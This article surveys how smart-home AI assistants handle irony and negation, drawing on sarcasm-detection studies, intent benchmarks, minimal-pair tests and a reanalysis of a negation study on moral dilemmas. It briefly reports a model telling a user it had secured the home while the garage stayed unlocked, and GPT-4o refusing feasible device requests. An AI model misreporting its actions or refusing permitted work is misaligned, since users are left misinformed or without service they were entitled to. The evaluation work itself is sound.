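Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Hewitt also gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 a set of 40 requests about moods and preferences. One person rated the responses, counting refusals as failures, and found no useful action in 30% of them. In another response, the model turned on the security camera and locked the front door but set the garage door to "unlocked", then reported to the user that it had taken measures to guard the home. It had locked the front door correctly, so the error didn't come from lacking the fact that locked doors keep people out.

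## Ironic commands

Someone who says "I'm freezing" leaves out the request but does feel cold. An ironic command is harder to interpret because the speaker asks for something they don't want. Suppose a room has reached 29°C and someone says to the assistant, "Great, make it even hotter." Taken literally, this is a clear request for more heat, but the speaker almost certainly wants less.

### A reversal that no word marks

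On the traditional view, which *A Survey in Automatic Irony Processing* (Zeng and Li, 2022) traces to Grice, an ironic remark means the opposite of its literal meaning. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (Joshi, Bhattacharyya and Carman, 2016) describes a related idea from the linguist Rachel Giora, who treats irony as negation without a negation marker. A negation detector like the one in *Converse* therefore finds no cue in an ironic "make it even hotter", so it has no scope to look for.

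The speaker also expects the listener to notice the irony, unlike a liar, who hopes to be believed. An ironic remark fails if anyone takes it literally, so speakers often give hints, such as exaggeration or misplaced praise. "Great" and "thanks" are common in ironic remarks, but people also say them to assistants sincerely.

Interpreting an ironic command as its opposite is a little too simple. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that an ironic speaker echoes a thought or remark while rejecting it. Someone who ironically asks for more heat in a room at 29°C is mimicking a request that no sensible person would make there. The irony rules out more heat, but it doesn't settle whether the speaker wants the heating off, the air conditioning on, or just some sympathy.

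Sarcasm is usually the hurtful kind of irony. Most researchers who build detectors use the two words interchangeably.

### Three systems in a hot room

Suppose the heater is running with a target of 30°C, and the room is at 29°C. Three systems might respond to "great, make it even hotter" like this:

| System | What it uses | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matcher | "hotter" | raises the target to 31°C |
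| Literal reader | the whole sentence | raises the target to 31°C |
| System with the room temperature | the sentence and the 29°C reading | asks, or lowers the target |

The literal reader normally does much better than the keyword matcher. For example, it would leave the target unchanged after "don't make it hotter". But its grasp of grammar doesn't help with an ironic command, and both systems take the same action, which is the opposite of what the user wants.

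The harm this does depends on the equipment. If it's summer and the heating is off with a target of 21°C, raising the target to 22°C changes nothing, because the room is already hotter than that. If an air conditioner is cooling the room, raising its target reduces the cooling.

The third system can treat the temperature reading as evidence of irony, but not as proof. The speaker may have a fever and feel cold, or may be warming the room before bathing a baby.

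### Complaints that sound like thanks

Suppose an assistant mishears a noise at three in the morning and turns on the bedroom lights. The user says, "Brilliant, thanks for the lights." This is a complaint, but it doesn't name an action. A keyword matcher might find "lights" and turn on more lights. A system that interprets the words literally might reply "You're welcome" and leave the lights on.

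The system should respond by undoing its last action. If a night light was at 10% before the mistake, it should return to 10% rather than turn off. This requires a record of the earlier setting, as does a cancellation such as "no, I didn't ask for heat".

The system also has to find the right action to undo. If a faulty schedule turned on the lights, the user's last request may have been to set an alarm for seven. Cancelling the alarm would make things worse, so the system should look for a recent change to the lights.

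An assistant that learns from its users can also learn the wrong response from an ironic remark. If one like *AdaHome* counted an ironic "brilliant, thanks" as a confirmation, it would become more likely to turn on the lights the next night. It should count the remark as a correction or, if it can't tell whether the user is being ironic, record nothing.

### Evidence from the home, the conversation and the voice

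One way a system can look for irony is to check whether the request conflicts with the device state, as it does when someone asks for more heat at 29°C.

Another cue is whether the previous action matched the user's request. If the user asked for heat and got it, "great, make it even hotter" is probably sincere. If the user asked for cooling and the heater came on, the same words are almost certainly ironic.

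The third is tone of voice, which seems the obvious place to look for irony, but early research gave reasons to doubt it.

*Yeah Right* (Tepperman, Traum and Narayanan, 2006) studied 131 uses of "yeah right" in recorded telephone conversations, 30 of them sarcastic. Two people who heard only the phrase agreed on whether it was sarcastic 53% of the time, when chance would give 44%. With a few turns of conversation on either side, they agreed 77% of the time, but chance agreement was also higher, at 66%.

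The researchers then trained classifiers on different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pitch, loudness and timing | 69% |
| Finer measurements of the sound | 77% |
| Context, such as laughter nearby | 84% |
| Context and the finer measurements | 87% |

The classifier that used only pitch, loudness and timing caught none of the 30 sarcastic cases and scored below the 77% that always answering "sincere" would have achieved. Laughter was the most useful context, occurring near 73% of the sarcastic uses and 22% of the sincere ones. However, a person annoyed with a thermostat may not laugh, and the study covers only one stock phrase.

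Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, found a similar need for context in writing. Three students judged 3,020 comments from the discussion site Reddit and could ask to see the surrounding discussion. On average, they asked to see it for 30% of the comments. The odds of a request were about 4.5 times as high for comments that at least one student finally judged ironic. A classifier based on word counts was also more likely to misclassify comments for which the students had asked for context.

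The students often withdrew a judgement of irony after seeing the context. One of them changed 86 judgements from ironic to sincere and only 30 from sincere to ironic. A home assistant that judges a sentence without its context might also find irony that isn't there.

### What current speech models do with tone

Models that work directly from audio, without a transcript, can use tone. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models respond differently when a user says the same words sincerely and sarcastically. One test sentence is "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" The model should thank a sincere speaker, but apologize to a sarcastic one and ask what went wrong. "Brilliant, thanks for the lights" can similarly be sincere or sarcastic.

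An automatic judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same reply to both versions will often get a 5 for one and a 1 for the other, an average of 3. These are some of the scores for sarcasm:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only, tone discarded | 3.01 |
| GPT-4o audio | 2.96 |
| Gemini | 3.26 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.67 |
| Kimi-Audio after training on tone | 4.54 |

Most of the models did about as well as a system that never received the tone. Training helped a great deal, but it used rewards modelled on the same kind of judge, and the sarcastic speech was synthetic. The trained model would probably do less well with a real person.

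Tone can also mislead a model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 7 billion parameters, clips from English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy. They compared its answers from the transcript alone with its answers from the transcript and audio together:

| Effect of adding audio | English (181 clips) | Chinese (406 clips) |
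|---|---|---|
| Missed sarcasm corrected | 23 | 34 |
| False alarms corrected | 1 | 0 |
| New missed sarcasm | 2 | 0 |
| New false alarms | 11 | 43 |

The audio improved overall results in English but made them slightly worse in Chinese. In both languages, it made the model more likely to label a line sarcastic, whether or not it was.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, traced many of these false alarms to raised pitch and irregular pauses. To test this, they took sincere recordings that two Qwen models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The models then labeled 34% to 61% of the English lines and 19% to 41% of the Chinese ones sarcastic, depending on the model and how much of the audio it received. The same changes misled Gemini 3 Flash Preview in only about 5% to 17% of cases.

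In the English clips, the sarcastic lines had a lower pitch than the sincere ones, but the models had learned a shortcut that links lively speech with sarcasm. People raise their voices for many other reasons, such as calling to a smart speaker across a noisy kitchen.

### No known collection of ironic device commands

There seems to be no public dataset of ironic commands to devices. The test commands for *AdaHome* and those of Shan and colleagues have no ironic category. *MiCU* (2026) has a much larger collection of 50,000 commands for 28 kinds of device, but groups them by device, not by whether the speaker means them.

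The closest work on assistants, *Alexa, what do you do for fun?* (Shani, Libov and colleagues, 2021), studied playful requests to Alexa, such as "turn off the moon", partly to stop the assistant from acting on them. Its list of request types has no category for irony. A request about the moon is fairly safe, since no home has a matching device. An ironic command is riskier because the assistant can carry it out.

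Developers therefore have to rely on general studies of sarcasm, whose results don't transfer well. In *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning*, Yi, Xia and Long (2025) trained detectors on six collections of online text and tested each on all six. A BERT-based detector scored 0.78 when trained and tested on the same collection of tweets, but at most 0.61 when either the training or the test used a different collection. Commands to a thermostat differ from tweets at least as much as these collections differ from one another.

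Sarcasm may also be easier to detect in acted speech than in ordinary speech. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only audio. Its F1 score, which combines how much of the sarcasm it finds with how often it is right when it labels speech sarcastic, was 75.3 on sitcom clips but 62.9 on spontaneous speech.

These studies show that models can detect some sarcasm and that tone produces false alarms. They can't show how often an assistant would mishandle an ironic command, because they include no device state and don't ask the model to choose an action. It is also unclear how often people speak ironically to assistants. Someone who doubts that the assistant will recognize irony may not use it, or may intend the remark for someone else in the room.

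### The cost of finding irony that isn't there

About half the clips in the English and Chinese collections are sarcastic. Ironic commands are presumably rare in homes, so a good score on these collections doesn't show that a system would perform as well there.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 household commands are ironic, and a detector catches 80% of ironic commands but wrongly flags 10% of sincere ones. On a test where half the commands are ironic, it would be right 85% of the time. Among the 10,000 household commands, it would catch 8 of the 10 ironic ones and wrongly flag 999 sincere ones. A system that reversed every flagged command would make 1,001 mistakes, compared with 10 for a system that took every command literally.

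Combining evidence helps. This detector flags ironic commands 8 times as often as sincere ones. Suppose also that a conflict with the device state is 20 times as common with ironic commands, and that a previous action contrary to the user's request is 30 times as common. If the three kinds of evidence are independent, the system can multiply these numbers by the starting odds of 1 to 999:

| Evidence of irony | Odds | Probability |
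|---|---|---|
| Tone | 8 to 999 | 0.8% |
| Tone and device state | 160 to 999 | 14% |
| Device state and previous action | 600 to 999 | 38% |
| All three | 4,800 to 999 | 83% |

The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since a heater that comes on by mistake also makes the room hot. If the two facts are not independent, the true probabilities would be lower when the system combines them. The table still shows why tone alone is far from enough to justify reversing a command.

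Prompting a model to look harder for irony can also make it misread sincere statements. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn that an assistant might carry out a sarcastic command. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, to classify lines from television comedies. It got better at recognising most types of sarcasm when prompted to compare the emotion of each line with that of the situation. But it classified only 66% of sincere lines correctly, compared with 91% when prompted to reason step by step. An assistant with that error rate would mistake about a third of its users' sincere commands for sarcasm.

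Users can also recover more easily when the system takes irony literally, because they can say "turn it down" and get the right result. When the system reverses a sincere request for heat, the user has already spoken plainly and can only repeat the request. People tend to repeat themselves in a louder, higher voice, which could make a model like those Chen and colleagues tested even more likely to classify the request as sarcastic.

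A system should therefore reverse a command only when the evidence of irony is very strong. At 14% or 38%, the act-or-ask rule favours a question, unless a wrong guess would do the user very little harm. A question such as "It's 29 degrees in here. Do you want it warmer or cooler?" works whether the speaker was being ironic, misspoke, or has a fever and meant the command literally.

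## Tests that separate understanding from keyword matching

If a system turns up the heating when a user says "make it warmer", it may have understood the command or merely matched the word "warmer". Finding out which requires a second command that differs from the first in the right way.

As a working definition, a system understands a command to the extent that its action changes when the meaning changes and stays the same when only the wording does. A program that turns up the heating whenever it finds the word "warmer" will respond to "don't make it warmer" as if it were "make it warmer". It will also miss "turn up the heating", which requires the same action as "make it warmer" but shares no words with it.

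The definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether anything like human comprehension happens inside the system. It also allows for degrees of understanding, since a system can handle "don't" well and "except" badly. People phrase commands in too many ways for even a huge table of commands and actions to cover, so a test with new sentences would soon reveal the gaps. This answers the objection that such a table would satisfy the definition.

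### The standard datasets

Researchers often test intent classifiers on these public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| SNIPS | 7 intents, such as playing music or checking the weather |
| CLINC150 | 150 intents from many areas of life, plus requests that fit none of them |
| BANKING77 | 77 kinds of customer question to a bank |
| HWU64 | 64 intents for a home assistant |
| SLURP | spoken requests to a home assistant, labelled with a scenario, an action and details |
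| MASSIVE | SLURP translated into about 50 languages, with 60 intents |

Scores on several of these benchmarks are now very high. Song, Naseem and Yuan (2026), in *DeepOpen*, report 98.0% on CLINC150, excluding requests that fit no intent, and 94.1% on BANKING77. The best earlier systems in their comparison scored 98.5% and 94.9%. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports 95.0% on BANKING77 for a finetuned encoder with under half a billion parameters.

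SLURP is harder than Fluent Speech Commands, another set of smart-home commands. A 7-billion-parameter model that Choi and colleagues trained identified 92% of SLURP's intents from written transcripts and 86% from clean recordings. All their models scored 100% on Fluent Speech Commands transcripts, so that test is no longer useful for comparing good models. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports 97.3% on a version of MASSIVE with only eight classes.

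Small differences between the top scores on BANKING77 mean little. Song and colleagues have three records of the same trained model, which show 2,895, 2,897 and 2,898 correct answers out of 3,080. *Label Errors in BANKING77* (2022) found that over 1,400 of the 10,003 training questions, or 14%, may have the wrong label. If the test labels are equally unreliable, a system that understood every customer perfectly would score only about 86%, and one that scored 95% must have learned to reproduce many of the labelling mistakes.

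BANKING77 is difficult mostly because its topics are close together, such as when a card will arrive and how long delivery takes. With eight examples per intent, one encoder with 22 million parameters scored 78% on its 77 intents but 86% on the 150 more varied intents of CLINC150. Other banking intents, such as exchange rates, are easy to detect by keyword, according to *RuleChef* (2026). A classifier can therefore do well on BANKING77 by learning which words go with which topic, without interpreting a "not".

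### Negations that a model can ignore

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, checked how much negation matters in eight popular collections of test and training data. They trained a program to find negation cues, including prefixes such as "un-", and counted the sentences that contained one. About 23% to 30% of sentences in general English contain negation, compared with 0.8% to 16% in seven of the eight collections. The eighth, a small collection of 804 sentences about what pronouns refer to, had 26%.

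The researchers then read the negated examples and judged whether removing the negation would change the right answer. Often it wouldn't. One question is about what a traveller should do "in case of unexpected costs", and the answer is to have money, whether or not the costs are unexpected. They also trained RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, on each collection and compared its scores on the two kinds of negation:

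| Task | Sentences with negation | Negations that don't matter | Score when negation doesn't matter | Score when it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 14.5% | 45% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Positive or negative film review | 16.0% | 63% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 8.1% | 97% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Does a text answer a question? | 8.7% | 98% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 7.1% | 96% | 0.85 | 0.57 |

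On the fourth task, the model scored 0.91 on all examples with a negation and 0.93 on those without. This small gap is weak evidence that the model handles negation well, because the tests rarely require a model to use the "not". Newer models would do better, but the tests would still have this limitation.

Command datasets are probably similar, though there seems to be no published count. Zhang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks had no dedicated tests of negation, so they built the Intent Semantics Toolkit from BANKING77, HWU64 and CLINC150. Sentences in command datasets also tend to be simple. *SLURP* (2020) reports that 74% of its own sentences, and 89% of those in a set of Snips voice commands, are in the two simplest grammatical classes. A simple sentence can contain "don't", but "don't turn off the heating until it's warm outside" is more complex.

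The way researchers collect the data may contribute. Haptik, a chatbot company, points out that most intent datasets are crowdsourced from people paid to write examples, and that real users' queries differ from these. Someone paid to write a request for music will probably write "play some jazz", not "no, not that one".

Even when negations do occur, a classifier may not need them to identify the intent. In "i don't need the shopping list delete it", the words "delete it" are enough. In "Don't talk", the negation changes the meaning, but a classifier can still ignore it if the dataset has an intent for muting the assistant and none for making it talk. It can simply learn that "talk" means "mute".

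### Scoring commands in pairs

Suppose a test has 1,000 commands, and in 20 of them a negation changes the right action. A classifier that ignores every "not" but makes no other mistakes scores 98%. A second classifier that handles all 20 negations but makes 25 mistakes elsewhere scores 97.5%. A developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the first classifier, even though it would turn up the heat when told not to.

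Minimal pairs prevent this. The developer pairs each of the 20 negated commands with its plain version, such as "don't make it warmer" with "make it warmer". The first classifier gives both commands in a pair the same action, but the right actions differ, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on the 40 separate commands, but zero if a pair counts only when both commands are right.

Pair scoring is stricter for every system. A system that chooses at random between the two actions gets 25% of pairs right, and one that is right 90% of the time on each half gets about 81% if its errors are independent. Partial effects, such as the small shifts in score that Zhou and colleagues found, don't count, because the thermostat responds only to the final answer.

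A test made up entirely of pairs like "make it warmer" and "don't make it warmer" would have a shortcut of its own. A program could get full marks by doing nothing whenever it found a "not". The test therefore needs other kinds of pair:

| Pair | Right actions | Shortcut it catches |
|---|---|---|
| "Make it warmer" / "Don't make it warmer" | raise / no change | ignoring "don't" |
| "It's warm enough" / "It's not warm enough" | no change / raise | doing nothing after any "not" |
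| "Make it warmer" / "Make it cooler" | raise / lower | using only the topic |
| "Make it warmer" / "Turn up the heating" | raise / raise | looking for "warmer" |

The same method works for device state, as in the Trek-Robust category that uses identical words in two homes. The triplet test for encoders is related, but it compares embedding distances instead of actions.

A system can fail a pair for reasons other than negation. If it raises the temperature for neither half, perhaps it couldn't find the thermostat. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) therefore look at negated questions whose plain version the model understands. Yoon and colleagues took the same precaution when testing newer models.

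### From CheckList to altered dialogues

CheckList, published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, turned this kind of testing into a routine. A developer lists the abilities a program needs, such as handling negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind uses simple examples with known answers. The second makes a change that should not affect the output, such as using a different name. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Templates make it easy to produce hundreds of examples. For a thermostat, "make the {room} {adjective}" yields 40 commands from ten rooms and four adjectives. The tests showed that commercial programs for telling positive opinions from negative ones handled negation poorly.

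Templates produce fairly uniform sentences that don't fit easily into a conversation. In *CoCo*, Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) developed a way to alter whole dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis, in which a program has to record what the user wants.

The original test was very similar to the training data. Over 99% of the train destinations in the test also appeared in the training data. When users said how many people a restaurant table was for, they also gave the day in nearly 40% of cases but a type of food in only about 2%. Ordinary requests such as "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" were therefore rare.

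CoCo creates such requests in four steps:

1. It takes the slots from one of the user's turns, such as British food at 18:00.
2. It drops, adds or changes some of them, for example by adding a party of eight.
3. A language model writes a new turn that expresses these slots and fits the conversation so far.
4. Two filters throw out turns that don't express exactly the right slots.

The researchers tested three programs. In the worst case, the share of turns with every slot right fell from 49.4% to 18.6%. When they instead reworded the original turns by translating them into German and back, the scores fell by at most 2 points, so a developer who tested only with paraphrases would have called the programs robust. The programs did well on only one half of the working definition, because their output stayed the same when the wording changed but often didn't change correctly when the meaning did.

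These programs are now six years old, so their scores are out of date, but the researchers also found a remedy that is still useful. Adding altered dialogues to the training data made all three programs more robust and raised the best one's score on the original test by 1.3 points.

### Requests that the home can't carry out

Another test for keyword matching uses familiar words in a request that the system should refuse. A thermostat's classifier can easily reject a question about tax law, because none of the words suggest a thermostat. "How do I keep my soup warmer at work?" is harder to reject because "warmer" also appears in requests to change the temperature. *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (2024) introduces five datasets of such requests, and the three standard classifiers it tested struggled with them.

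*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the collection behind Trail's larger tests, applies the idea to devices. Each of its simulated homes has at least 47 devices. A program listed every possible operation in each home, along with impossible ones that involved a missing device or a function the device lacks. GPT-3.5 then turned each operation into a user's request. The right output for an impossible request is an error message. The researchers checked a 10% sample from each home.

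These are some of the success rates, with and without four worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Possible request | Impossible request | Several impossible requests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, with examples | 67% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 74% | 87% | 62% |
| o3-mini, with examples | 84% | 88% | 64% |

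Without examples, Qwen did not correctly refuse any impossible request. If a user asks a model like this to set an air purifier in a room that has none, it still writes the call.

GPT-4o's scores of zero overstate how badly it did, because a group of requests counts as a success only if the model handles every part correctly. A measure that gives partial credit puts it at 55%. The test also had only 97 such groups.

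A test also needs possible requests, to catch models that refuse too often. Without examples, GPT-4o did much better on impossible requests than on possible ones, partly because it refused requests it could have carried out. For example, when a user wanted the bedroom light at 50%, it returned an error because the light was off.

All these models were released in early 2025 or earlier, and the newest ones would probably do better. But 7 billion parameters is still a realistic size for a model that runs at home.

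### Negation in the wrong place

A model can also notice a "not" and apply it to the wrong part of the sentence. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, designed a test to catch this. Each of its 1,261 questions gives a sentence, usually from Wikipedia, and four others. The model has to find the one that negates the main statement. An invented question about a house might look like this:

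| Option | For "The room that faces north is hot" |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | "The room that faces north isn't hot" |
| Local negation | "The room that doesn't face north is hot" |
| Contradiction | "The room that faces north is freezing" |
| Paraphrase | "It's hot in the north-facing room" |

A program that looks for "not" can't choose between the first two. One that treats "not hot" as "cold" may pick the third. These are the scores for choosing among the four options, where guessing would get 25%:

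| | With a short definition | With step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 73% | 76% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30% | 30% |

Eleven people who took a 50-question version with the step-by-step instructions averaged 78%, with scores from 58% to 96%. The two strongest models did better than most of these people would. The smallest model did little better than guessing, and its result matters more for a home device.

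When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose a wrong option, it chose the local negation about 71% of the time. So the model had often detected that the answer needed a negation but got the scope wrong. It made this mistake most often with two statements joined by a word such as "and".

The sentences are long, factual statements in English, so a high score is only indirect evidence about short commands. *Thunder-KoNUBench*, a Korean version by Jung, So and colleagues, matches how often each kind of negation occurs in real Korean. It too found that models do worse when a sentence contains a negation.

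### From passing a test to understanding

Suppose a home assistant passes one of these tests. The argument that it understands commands then goes like this:

1. The system passes the test.
2. It did not pass by learning patterns peculiar to the test.
3. The test items mean what their labels say they mean.
4. The system's answers show what it would do with a real command.
5. Therefore, the system understands commands of the kind in the test.

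The first premise is just a score, but any of the other three can be false. If either of the last two is false, the system can also look worse than it is.

Li, Guo and colleagues finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HomeBench's training data. Its score on single impossible requests rose from 0% to over 80%, and in every category it beat GPT-4o, which had been given examples. It did about as well on two kinds of device it had never encountered, which is some evidence that it learned more than a list of devices. But the same method produced the training and test requests, so the model could still have learned how this dataset expresses impossible requests.

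On Trek-Robust, a model finetuned on similar data usually failed to refuse when information was missing. An earlier study, *This is not a Dataset* (2023), found that even models finetuned on its large collection of negated sentences relied on surface cues, which didn't carry over to other kinds of negation. A developer can check for this by leaving a construction out of the training data, for example by training on "don't" and "not" and testing on "except".

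**Machine-written items.** Language models can quickly write thousands of test commands, but they sometimes get them wrong. About 15% of the negations in the Intent Semantics Toolkit are faulty. If a test of minimal pairs had the same fault rate, a perfect system would get only about 85% of the pairs right, and a developer might spend weeks trying to fix errors that were in the test.

So and colleagues found that language models often produced a local negation when told to write a standard one, so they wrote both kinds by hand. They used GPT models only to draft the contradictions and paraphrases, which people then corrected. Writing negations by hand is slow, but the test depends on getting them right. For a home assistant, 200 handwritten pairs are probably more useful than 20,000 that nobody has read.

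A model's score can depend on the answer format. So and colleagues tested models in two ways: by having them choose a letter from A to D, and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the four sentences as continuations of the prompt. After training on examples of standard negation, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters answered the same questions with a score of 26% by the first method and 78% by the second. It had learned to assign the correct sentence the highest probability but not to choose its letter.

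Neither figure measures how well the model would control a thermostat, because that involves writing a device call. Worked examples can also unexpectedly lower a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 92% with step-by-step instructions alone, but 83% when the prompt also contained ten solved questions.

### "Should" and "should not"

The clearest warning about answer formats comes from *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model read a statement that he should or should not rob the store, and had to answer "agree" or "disagree" before giving any reasons.

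The researchers counted a model as endorsing an action if it disagreed with a statement that someone "should not" do it. By this measure, four small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) endorsed the action 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". For a more complicated statement, that a man should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store, the endorsement rate was 100%. The first version of the paper concluded that these models endorse prohibited actions and can't reliably tell "do X" from "do not X".

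Turning the endorsement rates back into answers suggests another explanation:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Counted as endorsing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should do it | 24% | 76% | 24% |
| He should not do it | 23% | 77% | 77% |

The models answered "disagree" to about three-quarters of the statements either way. A model that usually answered "disagree" regardless of what a statement said about robbery would produce the same figures.

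For the revised version, two people read 198 of the responses, from all 16 models, and classified what each one supported. Of the 102 responses that the original measure counted as endorsements, 39 weren't. In 25 of those, the model's reasoning opposed the action. Elkins and Chun now treat the 77% and 100% as upper bounds. They also note that the more complicated statement changes more than the "not", so the 100% doesn't isolate the effect of negation.

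By the human classification, the models as a whole supported the action in an estimated 34% of cases after "should" and 26% after "should not", so the apparent jump in support disappeared. These estimates come from a small sample and combine strong models with weak ones, which means they don't rule out the jump in small models.

Part of the original finding still holds. The small models' forced answers barely changed when the "not" was added, which is a failure by the working definition. In 21 of 66 responses from these models, the answer also contradicted the reasoning that followed. A reader would often have concluded from the reasoning alone that the model understood the statement, but from the answer alone that it didn't.

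Using another model to classify the responses wouldn't have solved the problem. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the human classification 81% of the time, but it never used the categories for uncertain answers and refusals. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, put every response into the same two categories as the original measure.

The revised paper also stresses that its statements are proposals to evaluate, not orders, so the results don't show models disobeying commands. A test of a home assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by using real commands and checking the device afterwards. If the thermostat was set to 21°C before the user said "don't make it warmer", it should still be set to 21°C. An assistant that raises the setting fails the test, even if it then correctly explains that the user wanted no change.
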